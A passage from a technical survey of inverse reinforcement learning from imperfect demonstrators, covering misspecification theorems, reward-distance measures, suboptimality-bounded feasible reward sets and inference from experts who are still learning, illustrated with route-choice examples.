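A person can also be careful about one thing and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the path passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the arm comes to the laptop or was too busy to control the distance.

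Merker and colleagues gave each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(path))

Demonstrations determine only the products βᵢθᵢ. If the product for the laptop is near zero, the weight θ may be near zero because the person doesn't care about the laptop, or β may be near zero because the person wasn't paying attention to it. This is the same ambiguity between β and the size of the reward as before, but here it can make it impossible to tell whether the person has a preference at all.

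Their robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, judging the variation against simulated examples in which the demonstrator does or doesn't control each feature. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names one of the remaining features, for example by saying "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it fits the reward, it assumes a high β for that feature in the new demonstrations and a low β in the old ones.

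In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the extra demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot named the feature. The average change in that case was +0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. It was −0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and −0.016 when it first showed the person what it would do. The effect is small, and the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature and that participants knew all the goals.

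In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) assume that every demonstrator's record mixes actions from the same two policies, one optimal and one not, in unknown proportions that differ between demonstrators. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. The method uses these predictions and the estimated proportions to calculate the probability that each action came from the optimal policy, then updates the proportions and repeats.

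This separates the two policies but does not reveal which is optimal, because swapping their labels fits the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward poses a similar problem. In this case, an expert can identify the optimal policy by checking a few recorded actions. Pan and colleagues used five checked actions and found that one worked about as well. In the example with several habitual drivers, the method would separate trips by route A from trips by route B, and a single answer from the expert would then identify A as the better route, however many drivers preferred B.

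The researchers tested the method on four simulated robots with six demonstrators, who took only 5 to 15 per cent of their actions from the optimal policy. After further training in the simulator on a reward based on the estimated probabilities, the learned policy for the Ant robot earned 5,932. The best of the other methods without access to the true labels earned 1,473, and GAIL trained on only the optimal actions earned 5,542. On the other three robots, the new method earned less than GAIL trained on the optimal actions but more than the rest. However, the researchers set one parameter to the true average share of optimal actions, and all six demonstrators drew their bad actions from the same policy, as the method assumes.

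## The exact conditions on the expert (2022–2026)

A researcher who has only demonstrations, without the extra evidence from labels, rankings or checked actions, needs to know which experts a standard behavioural model can handle. The examples so far suggest that random slips do little damage, habits do a lot, and a wrong β is often tolerable. From 2022, researchers proved theorems about when such departures matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an expert may depart from each of the three standard models (strict optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy) before the inferred reward goes wrong.

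### Two functions from rewards to policies

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function f that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Given rewards of 1 for route A and 0 for route B, the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 returns "A on 73 per cent of trips". The real expert also turns rewards into behaviour, by some function g that nobody knows. If the true reward is R\*, the learner sees the policy g(R\*). With unlimited data, it settles on a reward R_H that explains this policy under its own model:

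f(R_H) = g(R\*)

The model is misspecified if f and g differ. It is robust to that mismatch if, for every possible true reward, every R_H that solves the equation is equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that the model recover an equivalent reward when there is no mismatch, and that the expert never produce a policy that is impossible under the model.

Skalse and Abate consider two senses in which rewards can be "equivalent". They can have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. Suppose route A is worth 1, route B is worth 0.9 and route C is worth −100. Swapping the values of B and C doesn't change the optimal policy, which is always to take A. But if A closes, a learner with the swapped reward takes C instead of B.

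### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Nobody can require R_H to equal R\*, because different rewards can produce identical behaviour even in an expert who fits the model perfectly. One reason is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. Choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

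Along any path, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so only −Φ(first state) remains, which no action can change.

In the motorway example, the right-hand lane gives 1 per step, the middle lane gives nothing and γ is 0.9. Let the potential be 10 in the right-hand lane and 0 in the middle lane. Under the new reward, staying in the right-hand lane gives 1 + 9 − 10 = 0, moving into it gives 9, and leaving it gives −9. A driver with the original reward likes being in the right-hand lane, while a driver with the new one likes entering it and dislikes leaving it. For both, moving over immediately from the middle lane is worth 9 and waiting one step first is worth 8.1. The two drivers therefore behave identically, including in how often they delay moving over.

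Random outcomes create a similar ambiguity. The traveller's shortcut leads half the time to a goal worth 1 and otherwise to a disaster worth −100. A reward of −49.5 for taking the shortcut, whatever happens, has the same average and produces the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between the possible next states.

Two rewards provably rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other. Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy policies stay the same under shaping and redistribution but change under any other change to the reward. A learner that correctly assumes either kind of expert therefore recovers the full ordering. A learner that correctly assumes a strictly optimal expert generally doesn't, because rewards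 with the same optimal policies can rank the other policies differently.

### What each model tolerates

The results for an expert who doesn't fit the assumed model are as follows:

| Assumed model | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it has the right ordering of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | Only if the expert is optimal and sometimes takes every optimal action | No guarantee, even for an optimal expert |
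| Boltzmann-rational | If the expert's most probable actions in every state are the optimal ones | Only if the expert is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum-entropy | If the expert's policy is the maximum-entropy policy for some reward with the right optimal policies | Only if the expert follows the maximum-entropy model, with any entropy weight |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the most tolerant. Its learner infers each action's value from its probability, using Q\*(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) plus a term that is the same for every action in the state. The most probable action therefore gets the highest inferred value. If that action is the best one, the learner finds the optimal policy whatever rule produces the expert's mistakes.

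Suppose a driver pays attention 70 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the three routes at random. The driver takes A on 80 per cent of trips, and B and C on 10 per cent each, although C's penalty is a hundred times the size of B's reward. A learner that assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational correctly infers that A is best, but also infers that B and C are equally good, so it has no reason to choose B over C if A closes.

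The condition must hold in every state and for every reward the expert might have. The habitual driver, who takes the worse route on 70 of 100 trips, fails it, and so does an otherwise excellent driver who usually makes the wrong turn at one junction. The maximum-entropy expert also fails it, as in the example where ten mediocre paths drew more trips than one better path. The maximum-entropy model is no safer with a Boltzmann-rational expert.

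The guarantee about optimal policies also has limited use. In the environment where the expert acted, the policy it supports takes the expert's most frequent action in each state, which a researcher could find by counting actions. The inferred reward would be more useful in a new environment, but Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change, even when the model describes the expert perfectly.

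Keeping the whole ordering is much harder. Suppose that on each trip a driver passes one junction where the wrong turn loses 1 unit of reward and another where it loses 1.5. The driver is careful at the first (β = 2) and distracted at the second (β = 0.5). A learner that assumes β = 1 at both infers losses of 2 and 0.75, so it identifies the right turn at each junction but ranks the two mistakes in the wrong order. The theorem allows β to differ between reward functions, so a driver may be more careful when the stakes are higher overall, but for any one reward function β must be the same in every state.

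### Why only the scale can be wrong

Most of these results follow from one lemma. For each true reward R\*, let t(R\*) be the reward that the learner infers. Then g(R\*) = f(t(R\*)), so the expert behaves exactly as it would under the model if its reward were t(R\*). The model is robust to this expert if t never changes the property that matters. Conversely, if a transformation preserves that property, applying it and then the model describes an expert whose departure from the model is harmless.

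A researcher can therefore list every transformation of the reward that preserves the ordering of policies and check how each one changes the model's policy. In the Boltzmann-rational model, shaping and redistribution leave the policy unchanged, and multiplying the reward by c gives the policy of an expert whose β is c times larger. No other transformations preserve the ordering, so a wrong β is the only harmless error. The same argument applies to the entropy weight in the maximum-entropy model. Many more transformations preserve just the optimal policies, since any change that leaves the best actions best does so.

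The assumption that the expert is strictly optimal does not allow for any error. The learner infers a reward under which the actions it saw are optimal, so if that reward has the right optimal actions, the expert was optimal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a better behavioural model might avoid these limits. They considered continuous models, in which a small enough change in the reward makes only a small change in behaviour. A continuous model that ignored the scale of rewards would predict the same policy for every reward, because shrinking a reward towards zero would not change the predicted policy, which must therefore equal the policy for zero reward. A useful continuous model has to respond to scale, and Skalse and Abate expect many future models to tolerate errors of scale for that reason.

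### A slightly wrong discount factor

Every model so far also assumes a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate proved that an error in the discount factor can change the optimal policies of the inferred reward for any behavioural model that is unaffected by potential shaping. An error in the transition probabilities can do the same for any model that is unaffected by redistribution. All three standard models are unaffected by both.

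For example, suppose a learner assumes that a driver's γ is 0.89 when it is really 0.9. One candidate reward gives 1 per step in the right-hand lane. Another comes from shaping the first with γ = 0.89 and a potential of −1,000 in the middle lane. It gives 110 per step for staying in the middle lane, 1,000 for moving right, 1 for staying there and −889 for moving back. At γ = 0.89 the two rewards produce identical behaviour, so the learner can't tell them apart. At γ = 0.9, the second reward makes staying in the middle lane forever worth 1,100 and moving right for good worth only 1,009, so the middle lane is better under the second reward while the right-hand lane is still better under the first.

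A similar problem arises when the outcome depends on chance. If the reward is 100,000 for reaching the goal by the shortcut and −100,099 for the disaster, the shortcut also averages −49.5 when it works half the time. If it works 51 per cent of the time, it averages about +1,951.

Using the wrong discount factor can be harmless if the learner plans with that same factor on the same road, at least under the Boltzmann-rational model. The optimal policy for its inferred reward is still to take the expert's most frequent actions. The mistake matters when someone uses the reward with a different discount factor or on a different road, or treats it as a statement of what the driver wants. The correct discount factor is also hard to find. Skalse and Abate point out that studies of how people discount future rewards produce a wide range of estimates.

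A learner that prefers simple rewards would never choose ones as bizarre as 110 and −889 for changing lanes. Skalse and Abate considered this objection, but the preference doesn't restore the guarantee, because the learner would be wrong about any expert whose true reward was the bizarre one. A researcher who knows that the true reward belongs to a limited class can rule out some of these cases by keeping the learner within that class. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible. If only one transition has a reward, shaping is impossible too. Under these restrictions the proof that errors must be harmful no longer applies, but harmful errors may still be possible. Limiting the rewards in this way seems reasonable for ordinary drivers, and the theorems are better read as showing that there is no general guarantee than as predicting large errors.

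### An assumption that fits almost any behaviour

The Boltzmann-rational model easily meets the condition that the learner never sees a policy that is impossible under the model because, as Skalse and Abate note, any policy that gives every action some probability is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. One such reward can be found by setting β = 1 and Q\*(s,a) = log π(a|s), then converting the Q\* values into rewards as ValueWalk does.

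The claim that an expert is noisily optimal for some reward therefore excludes only experts who never take certain actions. No finite record can show that an expert never takes an action, because one missing from a thousand trips might appear on the next, so data from one environment can't test the claim if the reward can take any form. Maximum-entropy models have the same problem, as the reward log π(a|s) showed. Armstrong and Mindermann fit any reward to any behaviour by varying the planner, but here the planner is fixed and changing the reward is enough.

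Restricting the reward makes the claim testable. Suppose the reward depends only on travel time, and at one junction a driver takes the route that is 5 minutes faster on 73 per cent of trips. At β = 1, each minute saved is worth 0.2. At another junction, the driver should take a route 10 minutes faster on 88 per cent of trips. If the driver takes it on only 30 per cent, no value of time fits both junctions. The researcher still wouldn't know why, since the slower route might have a better view, which the features omit, or the driver might take it out of habit. The test would also miss a mistake that matches a feature, because a driver who overrates motorways everywhere looks just like one who enjoys them.

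Watching the same expert in several environments can also test the maximum-entropy model. Under the model, two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. The model then makes definite predictions for a third environment, which the expert's behaviour can contradict.

Restricting the reward to a limited class doesn't make the models much more tolerant, however. Skalse and Abate proved that a departure from the model is harmless within such a class only if, for rewards in that class, the expert behaves like one the model tolerates without the restriction. The exception is models that can't recover the reward at all without the restriction.

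### How wrong the inferred reward can be

The standard of exact equivalence treats a reward that misorders two nearly identical policies as no better than one that misorders every policy. To distinguish small errors from large ones, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed a way to measure the distance between two rewards.

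Skalse and Abate measured how far apart two rewards are with a distance called STARC. They take the smallest version of each reward that shaping and redistribution can produce and scale it to length 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 when one reward is the negative of the other. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because a reward and a thousand times that reward are far apart but rank policies identically, and a tiny reward and its negative are close together but rank them in opposite orders.

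For a single repeated choice, such as a choice of route, subtracting the average reward gives the smallest version. The inattentive driver's true rewards were 1, 0.9 and −100, and the Boltzmann-rational learner inferred that route A was best and the other two were equal. The distance between the true and inferred rewards is about 0.50, although the learner was right about the best route.

On this measure, a wrong β or entropy weight causes no error in the inferred reward, no matter how wrong it is. But even a slight error in the discount factor or transition probabilities rules out any guarantee of a distance below 0.5. The proof uses two rewards that produce the same behaviour under one value of the discount factor but are a distance of 1 apart under another. Any reward inferred from that behaviour must be at least 0.5 away from one of the two. Armstrong and Mindermann's bound on regret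 has a similar structure.

Skalse and Abate also considered experts whose policy is always close to what the model predicts. No continuous model can guarantee a distance below 1 for all such experts, however close their policies are to the prediction. For example, if A is better than B by 0.004, a Boltzmann-rational driver with β = 1 takes A on 50.1 per cent of trips. If the real driver takes A on 49.9 per cent, the learner infers that B is better.

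This example also shows why the theorems' assumption of unlimited data matters. The share of A in a thousand trips has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone could easily reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof depends on rewards close to zero, which may be rare in practice. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, since shaping can make a reward arbitrarily large without affecting behaviour. Knowing that the expert is not nearly indifferent would rule out this counterexample.

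### When small model errors stay small

Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They described the reward by parameters θ and measured the error in the inferred θ by its squared distance from the true θ. They measured the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the model's.

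Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any behavioural model and any set of recorded actions, they constructed an expert who is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the learner's error in θ is more than half the largest possible squared distance. This expert differs from the model only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. If the record contains an angle of 3.217 degrees, for example, the expert is unusually likely to choose an angle almost exactly equal to it. The intervals contain so little probability that the divergence barely changes, but all the learner's data come from them. They regard this expert as contrived, since someone who often steers at 3.217 degrees would also steer at 3.218.

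Their positive result requires the log-probability of each action to be a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of θ. The constant c measures the minimum curvature. Under this condition,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between expert and model

The average is over the states the expert visits, and the divergence is measured at the true reward. Hong and colleagues illustrate the condition with someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and will not switch to vanilla if the reward for chocolate rises. They also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

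Let θ be the reward of A, with B fixed at 0, and suppose θ lies between −1.39 and 1.39. For the Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1, c is then 0.16. If the true θ is 1.39, the model predicts that the driver takes A on 80 per cent of trips. If the driver actually takes A on 75 per cent, the divergence is 0.0074 and the squared error can be at most 0.092. The learner infers θ = 1.10, which gives a squared error of 0.083. For the habitual driver, whose true θ is 1, the divergence is 0.40. Under the bound, the error in the inferred θ can then be as large as 2.2, which is enough to reverse the preference, and the actual error is 1.85.

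Hong and colleagues also applied the bound to experts with false beliefs about how the environment works and to experts who discount too heavily. Skalse and Abate found that no guarantee is possible for these same two kinds of error. The results are consistent because c can be positive only if every change in θ changes the expert's behaviour. Potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour, so c is zero whenever the reward can take any form. Hong and colleagues therefore need a reward with fewer parameters, and they explicitly assume that only one reward fits the data best.

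Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false in most real problems, that the curvature condition is hard to interpret, and that squared distance is a poor measure of how much two rewards differ. The last objection matters less when the features and their scale are fixed in advance, as in a route planner with a short list of road features. The bound is useful in that setting, but not for a neural network that can assign any reward to any action.

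Chan and colleagues, whose simulations also used a limited set of possible rewards, found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality damaged inference far more than the differences between biases did.

Skalse and Abate's theorems are also limited to finite sets of states and actions and a single agent who can see the whole state. The expert can be anyone, including a naive hyperbolic discounter, but the learner's model must be one of the three standard ones or share certain properties with them. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a learner who assumed hyperbolic discounting would be equally sensitive to small errors.

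### An expert who is optimal for a nearby reward

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) considered finite data and a learner who can choose the environments in which the expert performs. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the friction of an object before asking for another demonstration. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model. Demonstrations in each environment give information about some combinations of the weights, but they cannot distinguish, for example, weights whose rewards differ only by potential shaping or in unreachable states.

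The algorithm first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal the most about what is still uncertain. Villin and colleagues proved that the learned policy's loss shrinks roughly as one over the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments are available. In a new environment, the policy may have an additional loss from combinations of weights that none of the available environments reveal.

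They tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes. A version that skipped the initial round of trials did as well with 20 demonstrations as trying the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then moved at random, which showed that the ordinary squares all had the same reward.

In an appendix, Villin and colleagues extend the results to experts who don't fit the model. They assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model exactly, but for a reward that differs slightly from the true one and is the same in every environment. The learner's loss then has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations, as before. The other remains however many demonstrations there are, and is proportional to the expert's own loss, meaning how far the expert falls short of the best policy for the true reward in the worst environment.

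Villin and colleagues' assumption covers an expert whose β differs from the one the learner assumes. The upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in β. Suppose A is worth 1.39 and the learner assumes β = 1. A driver whose β is 0.9 loses 0.0016 per trip compared with the best policy, and a driver whose β is 0.8 loses 0.0068, about four times as much. These losses arise because Villin and colleagues measure performance by reward plus entropy, and a learner with the wrong β gives entropy the wrong weight. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β is harmless because it leaves the ordering of policies unchanged.

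The habitual driver also behaves like a maximum-entropy expert with a different reward, in which B is better by 0.85. Measured by reward plus entropy, this driver loses 0.40 per trip. A learner with unlimited data copies the driver's proportions and so loses the same amount.

The theorem doesn't cover this driver, however, because it requires the expert's apparent reward to be close to the true one. For a single decision with one feature between 0 and 1, and β = 1, the two may differ by at most 0.5, but here they differ by 1.85. The permitted difference shrinks as tasks get longer, and is less than 0.01 for a task with ten steps.

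## Inference without an optimal expert (2024–2026)

The methods described so far need a formula for how likely each mistake is, and a wrong formula can lead to a wrong reward. A researcher may find it easier to say how much the mistakes hurt performance. A racing team, for example, may not know why its junior drivers are slow but may know that none of them loses more than two seconds a lap.

Some recent work uses only this kind of knowledge. It sets an upper limit on each expert's suboptimality gap, which is the expected reward the expert loses compared with an optimal policy. The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which no expert exceeds the limit. Ng and Russell's inequalities of 2000 are the special case where the limit is zero.

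### One optimal expert and several worse ones

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observer has demonstrations from one optimal expert and several worse ones, each with a known limit ξ on how far its expected return falls below the optimal expert's. A reward function with values between 0 and 1 is feasible if it makes the first expert optimal and keeps every other expert's shortfall within its limit in every state.

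Suppose an optimal driver always takes route A, so A is at least as good as route B. A second driver always takes B and gets at most 0.5 less reward per trip than the optimal driver. A is then at most 0.5 better than B, which rules out a quarter of the reward pairs that the optimal driver's choice alone would allow.

The second driver is informative because they act differently from the first and still do fairly well. A driver who also always took A would add nothing. If the second driver took B on only a tenth of trips, reaching the same conclusion would require a limit of 0.05 per trip. Poiani and colleagues proved that, in general, the extra experts restrict only the value of actions that they take and the optimal expert never takes.

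An upper limit on an expert's loss can't rule out a constant reward, and neither can assuming the expert is strictly optimal. A positive lower limit does rule it out, and the theory covers that case too. If the second driver loses at least 0.2 per trip, A must be better by at least 0.2.

The limits have to come from somewhere, although nobody knows the reward. Poiani and colleagues derived them for experts with particular faults. For an expert who plans perfectly but with the wrong discount factor γ′, the gap is at most

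2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, the limit is about 1.8, while the largest possible gap is 10. With γ′ = 0.8, the limit is 10, so it rules out no possible gap.

Using the extra experts also takes more data. An earlier version of the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), proves that the number of samples needed can grow in inverse proportion to the smallest probability with which those experts take their actions.

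### Bounds for every demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound ε_k on its suboptimality gap, and the feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy all the bounds. The rewards of all state–action pairs must be non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes their scale. Otherwise, dividing every reward by a large enough number would bring any demonstrator within any positive bound.

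In the two-route example, the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, which already add up to 1. The habitual driver takes B on 70 per cent of trips and so loses 0.7 per trip on average, which makes 0.7 a truthful bound. No permitted reward gives this driver a larger loss, so the bound excludes none of them. But under the Bayesian method, a hundred of these trips were overwhelming evidence for B.

A second driver takes A on 90 per cent of trips and has a truthful bound of 0.1. If B were better by x, this driver would lose 0.9x per trip, so x can be at most about 0.11. If A is better, the driver loses at most 0.1 whatever the difference. The two drivers together are therefore consistent with every reward from "A is better by 1" to "B is better by 0.11". This set includes the true reward, but also equal rewards and some that slightly favour B.

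For problems with many states, Kim and colleagues wrote the feasible set as a linear programme. Let x_k be the discounted share of time that demonstrator k spends on each state–action pair, scaled to add up to 1, so that r·x_k is the demonstrator's average reward per step. A reward r is feasible exactly when some function v(s) satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ E[v(s′)] for every state s and action a

(1 − γ) E[v(s₀)] − r·x_k ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k

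where s₀ is the starting state. The first condition makes v at least as large as the optimal value in every state. The first term of the second condition is therefore at least the best possible average reward, and the demonstrator's true gap is at most ε_k. Conversely, if every gap is within its bound, the optimal value function itself serves as v. Both conditions are linear in r and v, so standard software can search the set.

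Each new demonstrator adds a condition, so the set can shrink but never grow. It shrinks exactly when the demonstrator's bound is smaller than the largest loss they could have under any reward still in the set. The habitual driver leaves the set unchanged, but the second driver shrinks it, because their bound is 0.1 and they would lose 0.9 if B were worth 1.

### Two ways to recover the rewards

The goal is to recover the rewards under which the true optimal policy is optimal, although no demonstrator follows that policy. Kim and colleagues measured the mismatch as the most the true optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set, which is 0.11 in the example. They proved two upper limits on this loss, both assuming the declared bounds are true.

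One limit depends on how close the demonstrators are to optimal behaviour. For any demonstrator, or any mixture of them, the mismatch is at most

(total difference between x and the optimal policy's x) + ε

The second driver's share of A is 0.1 too low and their share of B is 0.1 too high. Adding these two errors to the bound of 0.1 gives 0.3, which is looser than the actual 0.11.

The other limit can hold when every demonstrator is far from optimal, provided that they fail in different ways. Take a wrong reward, under which the optimal policy loses more than δ. Suppose there is also a right reward, meaning one that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator k for whom two things are true:

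- Under the right reward, k's loss is within δ of the declared bound.
- The optimal policy's lead over k is larger under the wrong reward than under the right one.

The wrong reward then can't be feasible, because k's total loss under it exceeds ε_k. That loss is the optimal policy's own loss, which is more than δ, plus the optimal policy's lead over k, which is more than ε_k − δ. If every such wrong reward has a demonstrator who excludes it in this way, the mismatch is at most δ, and a finite number of demonstrators is enough.

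Kim and colleagues describe this as a condition on coverage, but it also requires nearly tight bounds. Nobody can check it without knowing the optimal policy. The condition can't help with the two routes, because any change that makes B look better also narrows the advantage of always taking A over sometimes taking B.

### Choosing one reward from the set

Kim and colleagues choose the feasible reward under which the demonstrators, on average, most outperform a baseline policy that is presumably much worse, such as random choice. With one habitual driver and one good one, the average share of A is 60 per cent, against 50 per cent for a coin toss, so the method correctly assigns a reward of 1 to A and 0 to B.

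With three habitual drivers and one good one, the average share of A is 45 per cent. The rule then picks the feasible reward that favours B most, by 0.11. On the paper's measure this is a small error, since the optimal driver loses only 0.11 under the inferred reward. But a small error on this measure doesn't guarantee a good policy. A navigation app that plans with the inferred reward always recommends B, and its users lose 1 per trip under the true reward.

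Extra information can prevent this. If the good driver outperforms the habitual one by at least 0.3 per trip, A must be better by at least 0.5, because the shares of trips on which they choose A differ by 0.6. This ranking of the drivers, with its minimum gap, becomes another constraint in the linear programme.

### Where the older estimators keep an error

Kim and colleagues also proved that the error of maximum-entropy and ranking estimators can stay constant however small their own limit on the mismatch is. Their maximum-entropy example has one good demonstrator and many who always make the wrong choice. Suppose the driver who takes A on 90 per cent of trips has a bound of 0.1, and three others always take B and have a bound of 1. The three drivers' choices rule out no rewards, so the feasible set doesn't change.

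Together, the four drivers choose A on 22.5 per cent of trips. A maximum-entropy estimator that pools them and assumes β = 1 for each therefore fits the most extreme reward available, 0 for A and 1 for B. Making the good driver more accurate doesn't help if there are enough bad ones.

The proof assumes that the researcher fixes each β in advance from the declared bound and that every β is positive. Setting β = 0 for drivers with a bound of 1 would avoid the problem, because their trips would no longer affect the fit.

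The ranking example has three routes, and A is the best. One driver always takes A. Two take B except on about one trip in a hundred, when they take A, and one always takes C. The observer ranks each of the first three drivers above the one who takes C. The ranking estimator puts the whole reward on B because two of the three comparisons favour it. The bound of 0 for the optimal driver allows only rewards under which A is at least as good as B and C.

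This example depends on the observer not comparing the optimal driver, who takes A, with the two who take B. If the observer also ranked the optimal driver above each of those two, the same estimator would put the whole reward on A.

### Portals and arithmetic tools

In the main test, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid to a fixed goal. Twenty portals carried them from one square to another, and the optimal policy took the best action at each. Demonstrators ignored the portals they didn't know about. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, which was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Kim and colleagues recorded 100 trips per demonstrator and averaged the results over 20 random maps. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward.

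| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because none of its demonstrators was ever good. But they all headed for the same goal, which probably helped, since one reward at the goal could explain every trip.

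The comparison may also have been unfair to the maximum-entropy method. It used β = 1 for every demonstrator, while the rewards had to sum to 1 across 2,000 state–action pairs. Most rewards must therefore be tiny, and at β = 1 tiny differences in reward hardly affect behaviour. The measure is also flawed, because a constant reward would get the best possible score, 0.

The second experiment used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, as the scoring function. The task was to answer arithmetic questions with a chain of one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the researchers checked how often the model gave a perfect answer a higher score than an answer with one wrong tool name.

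The feasible-set method did this 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward. Four of the five demonstrators wrote "unknown" at any step that needed a tool, so a method that rewards common behaviour learned to prefer it. But the feasible-set method also had a baseline answer consisting entirely of "unknown" calls, which in effect marked "unknown" as bad. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of the bounds from that of this hint.

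### Who supplies the bounds

This approach needs no formula for mistakes, but the declared bounds must be true. If someone declares a bound of 0.2 for the habitual driver, whose actual loss is 0.7, the observer concludes that A is better by at most 0.29, and the set no longer contains the true reward. With a bound of 0, the only reward left makes the routes equal, which is the same result as under strict optimality.

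The data can't show that a declared bound is false. A constant reward satisfies every bound, so the set of compatible rewards is never empty.

The bounds are also hard to set because each must be a fraction of the total of all rewards. A supervisor might know that a driver wastes at most ten minutes a trip, but converting that into a fraction requires knowing something about the rewards. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching performance on validation data. In the grid experiment they set every bound to 0.1, whether the demonstrator knew one portal or all twenty. The method of Pan and colleagues estimates how often each demonstrator acts optimally and needs no declared bounds.

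### Experts who are still learning

A bound on the average loss doesn't show when the losses occur, and most people lose more at the beginning. For example, someone who has just moved to a town tries several routes before settling on one. This violates the 2007 Bayesian method's assumption that the expert's policy never changes.

Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could infer a reward by watching someone during learning instead of afterwards. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, showed that this is possible in a multi-armed bandit, a simple problem in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The observer sees the choices but not the payoffs. A driver who gives up on a route after three trips probably found it much worse than the others, and one who gives up after sixty only slightly worse.

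For two standard learning algorithms, Guo and colleagues built estimators that recover the payoff of every option with increasing accuracy as the record of the learner's choices grows. The observer must know which algorithm the learner uses and what the best option pays. If the learner tries an option n times, the error in the option's estimated payoff can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n. A fast learner soon abandons bad options, so their payoffs are harder to estimate.

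Some learners reveal almost nothing about their rewards. If a driver picks routes at random for a month and then always takes whichever did best, an observer learns which route that was but not how much better it did than the others.

Other work on sequential problems assumes that the learner follows a particular learning rule. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of the learner's policies and looks for the reward that explains each update. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's states and actions, but assumes that the observer knows the learning rate and that it is small.

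In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make weaker assumptions. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which films they like. They consider two kinds of learner.

A no-regret learner can use any method whose average loss per step, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. To find the best action, the observer can simply guess that it's whatever the learner did last. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a single repeated choice, the total loss from following this rule is at most the learner's total loss plus 1.

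In general, an observer cannot do better than this. A driver who takes A every day is a no-regret learner if A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, and also if both are worth 0.5. The two cases produce the same record, so in at least one of them the observer's estimate of the rewards stays wrong by a fixed amount, however long the record is.

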